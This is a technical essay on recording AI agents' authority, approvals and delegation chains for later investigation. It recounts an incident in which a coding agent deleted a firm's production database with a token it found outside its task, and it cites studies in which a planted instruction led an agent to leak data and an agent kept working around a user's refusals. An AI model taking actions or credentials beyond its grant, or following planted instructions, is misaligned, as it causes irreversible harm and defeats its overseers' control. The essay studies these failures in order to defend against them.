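Suppose Lena had cancelled all the agents' permissions at 09:23. The invoice archive checks every token with the authorization server, so it would refuse requests immediately. But suppose the firm's payment software reads the limits from the token itself and doesn't receive notice of the cancellation until 09:30. The payment at 09:25 would go through. The subagent would no longer have any granted permissions, but its token would still carry the old limits, and the payment software would still enforce them. Replaying the authorization server's records would correctly show that the payment was unauthorized, but not why the software allowed it.

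*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires the authorization server to invalidate a token immediately, but allows that the revocation may reach some servers later than others. The length of the delay depends on the kind of token. If the token is only a reference that the service has to look up each time, a revocation takes effect at the next request, but each request requires an extra exchange. A self-contained token needs no lookup, but the service must receive notice of the revocation some other way. A compromise is to issue self-contained tokens that last only a few minutes and make the agent renew them. If they last five minutes, no service should accept a revoked token for longer than that.

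A log entry showing a successful revocation request doesn't establish that the token was valid until then. The server gives the same success response if the token was already invalid, because the client couldn't act on an error. The investigator therefore needs the server's record of the token's status before and after the request.

To explain the 09:25 payment, the investigator would also need to know when each service received the revocation notice. The July version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (IETF, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted, prohibits services from continuing to use cached tokens or decisions after a revocation notice arrives. The payment software broke this rule at 09:25 if it had received the notice at 09:24, but not if the notice came at 09:30.

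The draft also lists the minimum contents of an audit log. They include the action requested, the decision and any revocation with its cause, but not the limits in force or the time each service received a notice. Elsewhere the draft requires enough monitoring to reconstruct the authorization context afterwards. A firm that recorded only the minimum could satisfy the list and still be unable to reconstruct that context.

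### A copy of the permissions or a reference to them

A log entry can contain a full copy of the permissions in force or a reference to the policy, the set of rules the service used to determine them. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that makes access decisions for other software, uses references. Its *Decision Logs* documentation says that each entry includes the policy revision the program used, the input data and the result.

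Logging a reference to the rules takes less space than logging a full copy. If a firm's rules take up 50 kilobytes and its agents make 100,000 requests a day, full copies add 5 gigabytes to the logs every day, while 40-byte references add 4 megabytes.

Copies also spread information that the firm may want to keep secret. If a log entry shows that the agent can pay up to €10,000 without approval, anyone who reads it knows how large a false invoice can be before a person checks it. If the entry only refers to the policy, the reader also needs access to the policy to learn the limit. Open Policy Agent can mask sensitive input, such as passwords, before it sends its logs elsewhere, but an investigator can't rerun a decision about a payment if the amount has been masked.

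The main danger with references is that someone may edit the policy. If the firm raises its general limit to €20,000 that afternoon and the 09:25 entry refers only to "the payments policy", an investigator who opens the policy the next day will conclude that the payment never needed Omar's approval. A reference to a numbered version avoids this, provided the firm keeps old versions for as long as it keeps the logs. The IETF draft calls for policies to be versioned and open to review. A hash of the policy in the log entry would also show whether anyone had altered the old version. A copy of the policy in the entry remains available even if someone edits or deletes the original.

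A versioned policy may still not be enough, because rules often depend on data stored elsewhere. If a rule lets accounts managers pay up to the limit for their grade, the investigator needs to know Lena's grade that morning. It therefore seems best to copy into the entry the few values that decided the request, here the limit, the invoice and the end time, and to add the policy's version and hash for everything else. This avoids copying the firm's whole policy 100,000 times a day.

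### Identifying a credential without storing it

To find out what an agent's credential permitted, an investigator needs to know which credential it used. A log shouldn't contain the credential itself, because anyone who reads the log could then use it. The IETF draft repeats existing OAuth advice to log an identifier or a hash instead.

A JSON Web Token can include an identifier in a claim called `jti`. The service copies this identifier into its log, and the authorization server keeps a record of the person, program and permissions associated with it. The identifier isn't a credential, so an attacker who steals the log can't use it to gain access.

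If a token has no identifier, the service can log a hash of the whole token. An investigator who later finds a token in a file can hash it and search the logs for every request that used it. If the token is long and random, nobody can feasibly recover it from the hash. The method is unsafe for ordinary passwords because an attacker can hash millions of likely ones and look for a match.

An agent that renews its token every few minutes leaves a series of identifiers or hashes, so the authorization server also has to record which grant each token came from. As with any bearer token, the identifier doesn't show which party presented the token. Munoz includes an optional field for the fingerprint of the agent's identity credential, which would help identify that party, but the existing implementation leaves the field empty.

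### The confused deputy

A correct check can still produce the wrong result if the service checks the wrong party's authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the engineer Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to files in a directory called SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

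A log of this incident would have correctly recorded the action as permitted, even though the customer's own authority did not cover the billing file. The compiler had its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply.

Hardy shows why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some people might legitimately send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler for every other sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. To send output to the billing file, the customer would have had to give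 the compiler a capability for that file, which the customer didn't have.

The firm's payment software could become a confused deputy in the same way. If the invoice subagent, which may not make payments, got the software to send a payment order, the bank would find that the software had permission and log the payment as normal. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a particular request. An investigator therefore has to check whether both the agent and its principal had permission for the request at the time. If the firm's rules let Lena authorise at most €10,000, a software token with no limit doesn't allow her to authorise more.

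But an agent can act properly even when its principal lacks permission. The compiler was supposed to write to the statistics file, although its customers presumably couldn't. An office agent may likewise keep its own log where Lena can't write. So for each request, the record should state whether the agent relied on its own authority or the principal's. With OAuth, a client credentials grant is a good clue that the agent relied on its own.

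### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database in nine seconds. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It looked for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

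In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request was authenticated and that Railway's systems treated it like one from a person's command line or an automated script. The token gave access to everything in the account. The volume's backups also disappeared from view, and PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that Railway later recovered the data. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it already did in its dashboard.

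The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. That reply contradicts the complaint about environments and resources but doesn't fully answer the one about operations, because the only option Abdelwahab describes as having detailed permissions is OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications. A project token might have protected other projects, but nothing in Railway's account suggests it would have allowed domain changes and blocked deletions.

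In this case, all four permissions would have been useful to an investigator. The founder had intended the token for domain changes, the token carried full access to the account, Railway enforced no narrower limit, and the agent used the token to delete a volume. The deletion would have appeared permitted in a log of only the access the token carried. An investigator could have identified the misuse only if someone had also recorded the token's purpose or which agents had permission to use it. Complete delegation records would have shown that nobody had passed this token to the coding agent, so an investigator could have concluded that the agent had taken it without authority.

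The agent's own explanation, which Crane calls a confession, can't replace such a record. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but it wrote this afterwards, in answer to a question, and the explanation may not describe what led to the request. A record made when the founder created the token would be better evidence. It would have listed the purpose as "add and remove domains" and the permission as "entire account", and anyone reviewing it could have noticed the difference before the agent found the token.

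## Approvals, refusals and overrides by people

Omar's decision at 09:22 raised the payment subagent's limit for one invoice. A record of the new limit shows what the subagent could do afterwards, but not what Omar knew or whether he gave the payment any thought. An approval is a person's decision to let one proposed step go ahead, made after the agent proposes the step and before the agent carries it out. Software also writes "approved" in its logs for several other events, most of which involve no decision about the step.

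### Entries that look like approvals

| How the step went ahead | Example | What a person decided about this step |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Omar answers a prompt about one invoice | That it may go ahead |
| Prior consent | Lena agrees at 09:00 to let the agent pay the week's suppliers | Nothing; she agreed to the task as a whole |
| Standing rule | Payments up to €10,000 need no prompt | Nothing; someone decided about the whole class in advance |
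| Default that allows | Nobody wrote a rule, and the software permits whatever no rule forbids | Nothing, and perhaps nobody at the firm ever considered the matter |
| Time-out that counts as yes | A prompt stays unanswered for ten minutes and the software proceeds | Nothing; the person may not have seen the prompt |
| Review after the event | Omar looks through the payments next morning | Whether the payment was acceptable, once it had gone |

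If a standing rule let a payment through, an investigator should ask the person who wrote the rule, not whoever was on duty, whether it was meant for cases like this one. A default may have no author at the firm, because the software's supplier chose it. Time-outs are the easiest to misread. If the software writes "approved" when the time limit expires, the entry looks the same as a person's approval, so the record should contain "no answer" and the rule that treated no answer as approval.

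Some people prefer to review an agent's actions afterwards. Markus Nispel, an executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approving every action doesn't create accountability and that people should evaluate outcomes instead. In his example, an agent repairs a network at 2 a.m., and in the morning a person checks a summary linked to the logs and the agent's reasoning. He contrasts this with a badly built agent that makes three further changes that nothing flags, so the person reading the logs assumes all is well. This kind of review depends on the quality of the log, and it works much better for network settings that an engineer can change back than for payments the firm may never recover.

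### Refusals and overrides

A refusal should be recorded as fully as an approval, partly because its extent is often unclear. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. The study doesn't establish whether it did, and a log containing only "denied" wouldn't either. The record should show whether the person refused one command or the whole aim behind it.

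Kühlewind and Birkholz would put approvals and refusals in what they call interaction records, which cover everything that passes between the user and the agent. They also want a record when an agent should have asked a person and didn't. This second record is harder to produce because no prompt appeared and nobody answered. If the payment subagent had paid the €14,000 invoice at 09:20 without asking, the firm could have found the omission only by comparing the payment with the limit in force.

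An override is a decision by a person that replaces what the agent or a safeguard would otherwise have done. A person may stop or change what the agent proposed, or allow something that a safeguard had blocked. Omar's approval overrode a safeguard, because the limit had already stopped the invoice.

When a person corrects an agent's action before letting it proceed, the record needs both versions. If Omar had corrected the payment amount and the record kept only the corrected order, that order would appear to be the agent's own work. When a person releases a blocked step, the record needs to show which safeguard blocked it, why it was blocked and why the person lifted the block. Suppose a fraud check had stopped the payment because the account was new, and Omar had released it because he knew the supplier. An entry with only "approved by Omar" would omit the fraud warning, which an investigator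 would most want to know about.

### What an approval record has to contain

| Field | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|
| The person who decided | An investigator has to be able to question them |
| How the system identified them | A display name in a chat channel is weaker evidence than a sign-in with a fingerprint |
| The exact action and its arguments, as a hash | The hash ties the decision to one order and exposes any later change |
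| What was on the screen | People can decide only about what they know |
| The choice and its meaning | "Yes" might mean "I have checked this invoice" or only "the agent may exceed its limit" |
| The time | The decision has to come before the step |
| The expiry and number of uses | A yes for one payment on Monday should not cover another on Friday |

The hash matters most for connecting a decision to an action. *Provable Authority*, by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), describes a protocol for payments that the company ChainIT sells, and its method for binding an approval to an order works with other record formats too. In simplified form it has five steps:

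1. The software writes the proposed order in a fixed format. The format has to settle details such as decimal places and the order of fields, because "14000" and "14000.00" would produce different hashes.
2. It computes a hash over the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, period of validity and other fields.
3. The approver sees the important fields and approves that hash.
4. Just before sending the payment, the software that connects to the bank rebuilds the order from the instruction it is about to send and computes the hash again.
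5. If the hashes match and the other checks succeed, it sends the payment and uses up a credential that works only once.

If anyone changes the account between steps 3 and 4, the hashes differ and the approval no longer applies. Under the same arrangement, an approver can cover forty invoices with a single click only if the record ties that click to each of the forty orders.

Approval records that an outsider could verify are still rare. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten runtimes, the software that runs agents, and found none that produces one. They also point out that a signature proves what a person's device signed, but not what the person saw. The firm therefore has to record the screen separately. Instead of storing a screenshot every time, it can keep each version of the approval prompt's layout and the values that filled it. It can then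 redraw Omar's screen later and see that the layout had no place for an account number.

US drug regulation has required part of this since the 1990s. Under 21 CFR Part 11, the Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records and signatures, a signed record must contain the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The signature must also be linked to the record so that nobody can detach it by ordinary means and attach it to something else. The rule doesn't apply to supplier payments, but recording the meaning of Omar's signature would have been useful at Lena's firm. He might have been approving a higher limit, confirming the accuracy of the invoice or approving the payment itself, and he would be answerable for something different in each case.

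Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must also verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified the match. The Act doesn't class paying invoices as high-risk, so none of these requirements would cover Omar.

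The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. Part 11, the American rule, specifies what a signature has to mean but not whether the signer was able to judge. Article 14 of the Act covers that ability, but the Act's logging rule, Article 12, requires a named verifier only for remote biometric identification.

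### Whether Omar approved this payment

Omar clearly approved paying the supplier €14,000 for that invoice, but he did not know the account had changed. Whether he approved the payment made at 09:25 depends on whether the account was part of what he decided.

The account number missing from Omar's prompt matters because it determines who receives the money. The prompt presumably left out the bank's reference number too, but nobody would call the approval invalid for that reason. European payment rules, which Blackburn and colleagues cite as a precedent, tie a payer's authentication code to a specific amount and payee. Omar's prompt showed an amount but identified the payee only by name, so he couldn't tell whether the money would go to the supplier or to someone else whose account number was listed beside the supplier's name.

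Whether a hash would have stopped the payment depends on when the number changed. If the email altered it after 09:22, the order sent at 09:25 would have had a different hash from the one Omar approved, and the payment would have failed. If the false number was already in the proposal, the hashes would have matched, and the firm would have cryptographic proof that Omar approved an order containing an account number he had never seen. That proof would mislead an investigator who took it at face value, which is worse than having no proof.

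The most accurate finding is that Omar approved an exception to the limit so that the firm could pay the supplier, and the firm's software used the exception to pay someone else. The subagent's permissions allowed the payment, but no person had approved it as it was sent.

The firm could object that Omar approved "the invoice" and could have looked up the account number in it. That objection would have some merit if the prompt linked to the invoice. The record should therefore show whether the link was there, whether he opened it and which version it led to, since a forged invoice would have confirmed the false number.

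### What coding agents log about each decision

Coding agents ask for approval more often than most other agents, and their makers have published what they log. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can export an event called `tool_decision` each time it or its user decides whether a tool may run. The event includes the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the time, whether the decision was to accept or reject, and one of six sources:

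| Source | Origin of the decision |
|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without a prompt, for example because a rule matched |
| `hook` | A check that someone had added to Claude Code returned the decision |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "yes" and asked not to see the prompt again |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "yes" once, or for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | The user closed the prompt without answering |
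| `user_reject` | The user chose "no" |

This distinguishes decisions made by people from those made by configuration, and treats an unanswered prompt as a rejection, which is safer than treating it as an approval. Anthropic lists the same sources for Claude Cowork, another of its agents. But several of the values cover more than one kind of event.

The broadest is `config`. It can mean that the tool was allowed by the project's settings, the user's own rules, the company's policy, the current permission mode or an earlier grant for the session, or that Claude Code treats the tool as harmless. The event doesn't show which of these applied. Suppose a developer answers a prompt on Monday by allowing a command permanently, and the agent runs it two hundred times that week at the command line. The log will contain one `user_permanent` entry followed by two hundred `config` entries, and nothing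 in the `config` entries will link them to Monday's decision.

An entry whose label starts with `user` doesn't always record a new decision by a person. In sessions that another program runs, Claude Code logs `user_permanent` again each time a saved rule later matches, so two hundred of these entries may come from one human decision. Versions before 2.1.216 also logged `user_reject` when the prompt itself failed, for example because the input stream closed, so older logs may show a refusal by a user who was never asked.

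The event omits the details of the command unless the firm switches them on. Even then, the logged parameters may differ from those of the command that ran, because the permission decision can rewrite them. A difference is useful evidence that a person or an added check changed the agent's proposal. The event has no hash of the full action and no field for the text on the screen.

Two other records help to fill the gaps. Claude Code can log how long it waited for a permission decision. A half-second wait suggests that the user didn't study a long command, though they may have read some of it. Claude Code also logs changes of permission mode, including the old mode, the new one and in most cases the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. These changes matter because a single one can override many later prompts.

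The name attached to a decision may also mislead. In Claude Tag's shared channel sessions, Claude works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* warns against relying on the user fields to identify who requested the work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similarly named event, `codex.tool_decision`. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says it records whether a tool call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Codex doesn't send its events anywhere by default, so a firm that wants a central record has to turn this on before anything goes wrong.

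Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer, whose decisions fit neither the `user` nor the `config` label. A code change from 19 March 2026, gabec-openai's *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, gave such approvals their own label, `automated_reviewer`. This matters to an investigator because logging the reviewer's decision under `user` would attribute it to a person who had never seen the request, and logging it under `config` would make it look like the result of a fixed rule.

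OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses approval records to investigate security alerts. When a security tool raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent examines the original request, the approval decisions and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team. A wrong label in the approval record can therefore affect which incidents get serious attention, as well as the final report.

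### From "a person approved" to "a person is responsible"

Firms often add approval prompts in the belief that whoever clicks "approve" will then be responsible for the result. The argument needs more premises than it seems to:

1. The person, and not a rule, a time-out or another program, made the decision.
2. The decision was about the action that the agent then took.
3. The person gave the request some attention.
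4. The person understood, or could easily have found out, what would happen.
5. The person could realistically have refused.
6. The person had the authority to approve an action of this kind.
7. Therefore the person is responsible for the action.

A good log can establish who made a decision, and a hash can establish what the decision was about. Whether the person paid attention, understood the request and was free to refuse depends on people and on the design of the prompt. The record usually contains little about these conditions, so evidence has to come from studies of how people behave.

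Many users stop paying attention to approval prompts because there are too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompting, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, typically because they showed a command and not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports describe things that went wrong, so the figures don't show how often such approvals cause no harm.

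Repeated approvals are also poor evidence of trust. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. That pressure can also make people less free to refuse. A developer who would miss a deadline by refusing can still say no, but if the manager who set the deadline later points to the approval, the manager is leaving out part of why the developer gave it.

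### Experiments with reviewers

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven excess actions. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

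| Group | Excess actions approved when a prompt appeared |
|---|---|
| Every action needs approval | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| AI reviewer first | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The participant's own standing rules | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The people who had written rules approved the most. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision until a prompt appeared and then said yes. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, 133 followed an approval and 15 ran automatically. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

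The comparison between groups has weaknesses. Participants with rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so the comparison leaves out actions they had already banned or allowed, and Yan later added some participants to that group without random assignment. The result for people asked to approve every action doesn't depend on this comparison. They approved two in five of the excess actions and spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

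Not all these approvals were mistakes. Of the 34 people who saw every prompt, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but a traveller might well want it, and approving an extra step is a normal way to extend a task. Yan therefore distinguishes what the task required from what a participant wanted. An investigator can't make this distinction from the log, which records a welcome phone call and a careless approval to read private messages in the same way.

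The clearest evidence on understanding comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), who studied requests that look harmless alone but break an earlier instruction from the user. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, but the file's contents were copied from data the user had not allowed the agent to send.

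Eighty volunteers, twenty for each design of prompt, made 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
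| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, people approved more than half of the actions they should have stopped. Giving them more information produced most of the improvement. The further improvement from the log to the statement of the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points in these approvals, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The two fuller designs did equally well on violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30.

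These figures can be used to estimate how strongly an approval indicates that a request was safe. Of the 176 requests that people approved with the short description, 66 were unsafe, compared with 29 of 132 with the last design. Real agents presumably make unsafe requests less often. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, and people approved safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the study, an approval would lower the chance that the request was unsafe from 1% to about 0.6% with the short description and about 0.3% with the last design. An approval based on a short description would therefore be very weak evidence that the action was safe. It may be even weaker in practice, because people who rarely see an unsafe request get used to saying yes, a risk that Hossain and colleagues also raise. Their participants were unpaid volunteers, and professional reviewers might do better.

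They also tested an automatic block, which stopped an agent whenever their monitoring software found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. For two small language models, the block reduced the runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each, but each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The system test and the experiment with people used different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that software should handle the violations it can detect and people should handle the uncertain cases. The record would then have to show what the software couldn't determine, because a person who allows an uncertain step is overriding a safeguard.

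Someone who accepts the job of checking payments and then clicks without reading is responsible for that failure, even if they didn't understand the payment. But carelessness doesn't explain an error that a careful approver would also have missed. Omar couldn't have learned about the account from the prompt, however carefully he read it. He is answerable for the amount and the supplier, and perhaps for not asking where the money was going, while the firm is answerable for leaving the account number out of the prompt.

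### The approver's own authority

An attentive and well-informed approver may still lack the authority to approve. In Blackburn and colleagues' protocol, the approver must hold independent authority from the organisation for the proposed transaction, and approval doesn't make up for a lack of that authority. The protocol looks up each person's authority in a versioned record of who may act, for what purpose, up to what amount and with whose agreement.

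In their example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets an agent pay known suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and the second approver must both approve the same hash, and the software then checks again that their authority and the firm's policy still allow the payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limit, so the $5,000 limit still applies to its next proposal. Omar's exception for "that invoice only" was also meant to cover a single payment, but it took the form of a higher limit for the subagent. Tying the approval to one exact order would have given the subagent no higher limit to misuse.

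Nothing in the firm's logs shows that Omar was entitled to lift the limit. The investigator would need the firm's rules in force at 09:22, including the highest amount Omar could approve and whether he could make exceptions to a limit that Lena had set. If he could approve no more than €12,000, the approval was genuine but invalid, and the software should have rejected it. If the firm required two people to approve payments above €10,000, Lena's instruction at 09:00 couldn't count as the second approval, because she gave it before the agent proposed this payment.

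When approval prompts go to whoever is available, it is easy to omit the check that the person has authority to approve. A colleague in a chat channel may know the supplier and answer the prompt without having any authority over the firm's money. The record should therefore include the approver's name, the role in which they approved, and the version of the rules that gave them the power to do so.

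Blackburn and colleagues concede that their protocol can't prevent someone from deceiving a properly authorised person about the beneficiary. It treats a changed destination account as high-risk and requires stronger checks before the payment goes ahead. The check that mattered for Omar was comparing the new number with one the supplier had confirmed outside the email. Without that comparison, he might well have approved the false account even if he had seen it on his screen.

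## How tokens record the path from user to subagent

A delegation chain is the ordered list of parties through which authority passed from a person to the final actor. In the payment case, it consists of Lena, the office agent and the payment subagent. The bank's log contains none of these names, but the tokens the agents used inside the firm could have carried all three. The established way to record them in tokens is token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardised in RFC 8693.

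### One exchange at 09:05

After Lena's instruction at 09:00, the office agent holds a token with her as its subject. To pass on the authority to pay, it exchanges that token for a new one:

1. The office agent authenticates to the firm's authorization server and asks for a token that the firm's payment software will accept.
2. It attaches the token from 09:00 as the subject token.
3. It attaches an actor token for the payment subagent.
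4. It asks for permission to make payments only, because this subagent doesn't need to read invoices.
5. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy lets the subagent act for Lena.
6. The server issues a new token, which the office agent hands to the subagent.

The new token might contain the following claims. The example uses clock times for readability, and `firm_payment` is a type the firm defined.

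```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.firm.example",
  "sub": "lena",
  "iat": "09:05",
  "exp": "12:00",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "firm_payment",
    "max_amount_each": "10000.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "office-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is Lena, the principal. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the `act` inside it identifies the previous one. In a longer chain, the earliest actor is the most deeply nested, so an investigator starts with Lena and reads the actors from the inside out.

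The office agent's entry is the easiest one to lose. Lena's first token came from an ordinary sign-in, so it probably listed the office agent as the client that obtained it and had no `act` claim. To keep the office agent in the chain, the authorization server has to record that client as an earlier actor when it issues the second token, which RFC 8693 doesn't require. That record can also name the wrong party. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that a client identifier belongs to a registration, which several programs or instances may share, so it may not identify the party that acted.

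RFC 8693 has another claim, `may_act`, for permission given in advance. If Lena's 09:00 token had contained `may_act` with the payment subagent's identifier, the server could have relied on it in step 5. An investigator could then tell that the permission to delegate existed before the exchange. But the claim identifies only one party, and the office agent needed two subagents that morning. The claim also can't have its own expiry time. If the server decides from its own policy instead, the reason for allowing the delegation stays in the server's settings.

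After Omar's approval at 09:22, the server would issue a replacement token with the same names and an exception of up to €15,000 for the one invoice. Omar neither made the request nor passed authority along the path, so he does not belong in an `act` claim.

### Earlier actors and access decisions

RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain, according to section 4.1, "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". The payment software may therefore refuse an order because Lena has no right to pay, or because it doesn't accept the payment subagent, but not because the office agent appears in the chain.

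Later proposals don't always follow this. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, describe nesting as a way for services to trace earlier actors when making authorization decisions. A firm could have good reason to want that, for example to block any payment that had passed through an agent with access to outside email. Under RFC 8693, such a rule fits better in the authorization server, which handles each agent's token request in turn.

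The restriction also makes the evidence less reliable. A wrong `sub` tends to make requests fail, which leads somebody to investigate, but every request still works when a nested `act` claim is wrong or missing. A firm could produce incomplete chains for a year and discover the problem only when it needed a complete one.

### Whether the nested chain is enough for an audit

A firm that already uses token exchange might argue that it needs no further record of delegation:

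1. The chain includes every party that passed authority on.
2. It lists them in the right order.
3. Each listed party really did pass authority to the next.
4. The token shows how much authority each of them passed on.
5. The service copies the chain into its log.
6. Therefore the log shows how the final actor got its authority.

The chain is complete only if the agents exchange tokens at every hop, instead of passing on their own, and the server names both parties at each exchange. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and extending the path across exchanges.

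RFC 8693 also doesn't specify what to do when the same actor appears twice. Suppose the payment subagent exchanges its token for another, and the server nests the subagent's identifier a second time. The subagent may only have needed a token for a different service, or it may have handed the job to another run of itself. If all fifty runs that morning share an identifier, the token looks the same in both cases.

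The order of the actors is more reliable because the nesting fixes it. But an `act` claim only identifies the actor, so it doesn't record when each delegation happened. The replacement token shows that it was issued at 09:22, but not that the office agent delegated at 09:05. A single chain of actors also can't represent two paths that meet. If the payment subagent got its authority from the office agent but its instructions from the invoice subagent, the chain would include only the office agent.

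A valid signature on the token does not prove that every listed hop took place, because the authorization server alone writes the chain and the office agent leaves no signature or other evidence of its own in it. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a companion to McGuinness's draft, similarly says that without separately signed evidence of earlier hops, the reader must trust the current token's issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully.

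This matters more in a dispute with an outsider than in the firm's own investigation. The firm's investigator already relies on the same server for sign-ins, limits and expiry times, so has little reason to distrust it only about the nested names. The server's log would also normally show which client requested the exchange. But suppose the firm had rented the office agent from a supplier, and the supplier denied that its agent had ever delegated payments to anyone. The firm could answer only with a statement from its own server.

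Even inside one firm, the token doesn't record how much authority each party passed on, because it has only one set of permissions, those of the latest hop. If the office agent had asked for a limit of €5,000 for the subagent and the server had mistakenly allowed €10,000, the token would be identical to the one above. RFC 8693 allows a new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it.

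In the standard, Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event, after which cancelling the first token need not affect the second. So if Lena had cancelled the office agent's token at 09:23, an investigator couldn't infer that the subagent's token had stopped working too.

RFC 8693 doesn't require a service to copy the chain into its log, but a firm can configure its own services to do so. If the firm also keeps complete logs of token exchanges, the nested chain is probably enough to establish which agents a request passed through inside the firm. It can't establish what each agent was allowed to pass on, and it gives an outsider little reason to believe that the list of agents is accurate.

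### A separate record for each hop

Liu and colleagues, who include engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, want to fill these gaps with a new claim, `delegation_chain`. It sits beside `act` in the token and contains a record of each transfer from one agent to another. The record of the 09:05 hop might look like this:

| Field | Status in the draft | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `delegator_id` | Required | The office agent |
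| `delegatee_id` | Required | The payment subagent |
| `delegation_timestamp` | Required | 09:05 |
| `scope` | Optional | `payments` |
| `delegated_policy` | Optional | Up to €10,000 per payment until 12:00 |
| `operation_summary` | Optional | Pay the week's supplier invoices |
| `root_evidence_ref` | Depends on the deployment | A reference to the record of Lena's instruction |
| `delegator_signature` | Recommended | The office agent's signature over the fields above |
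| `as_signature` | Required | The authorization server's signature over the same fields |

The chain starts with the first agent, so it has one record even though authority was passed on twice. Lena appears in the token's `sub` claim, and the reference points to what she agreed to.

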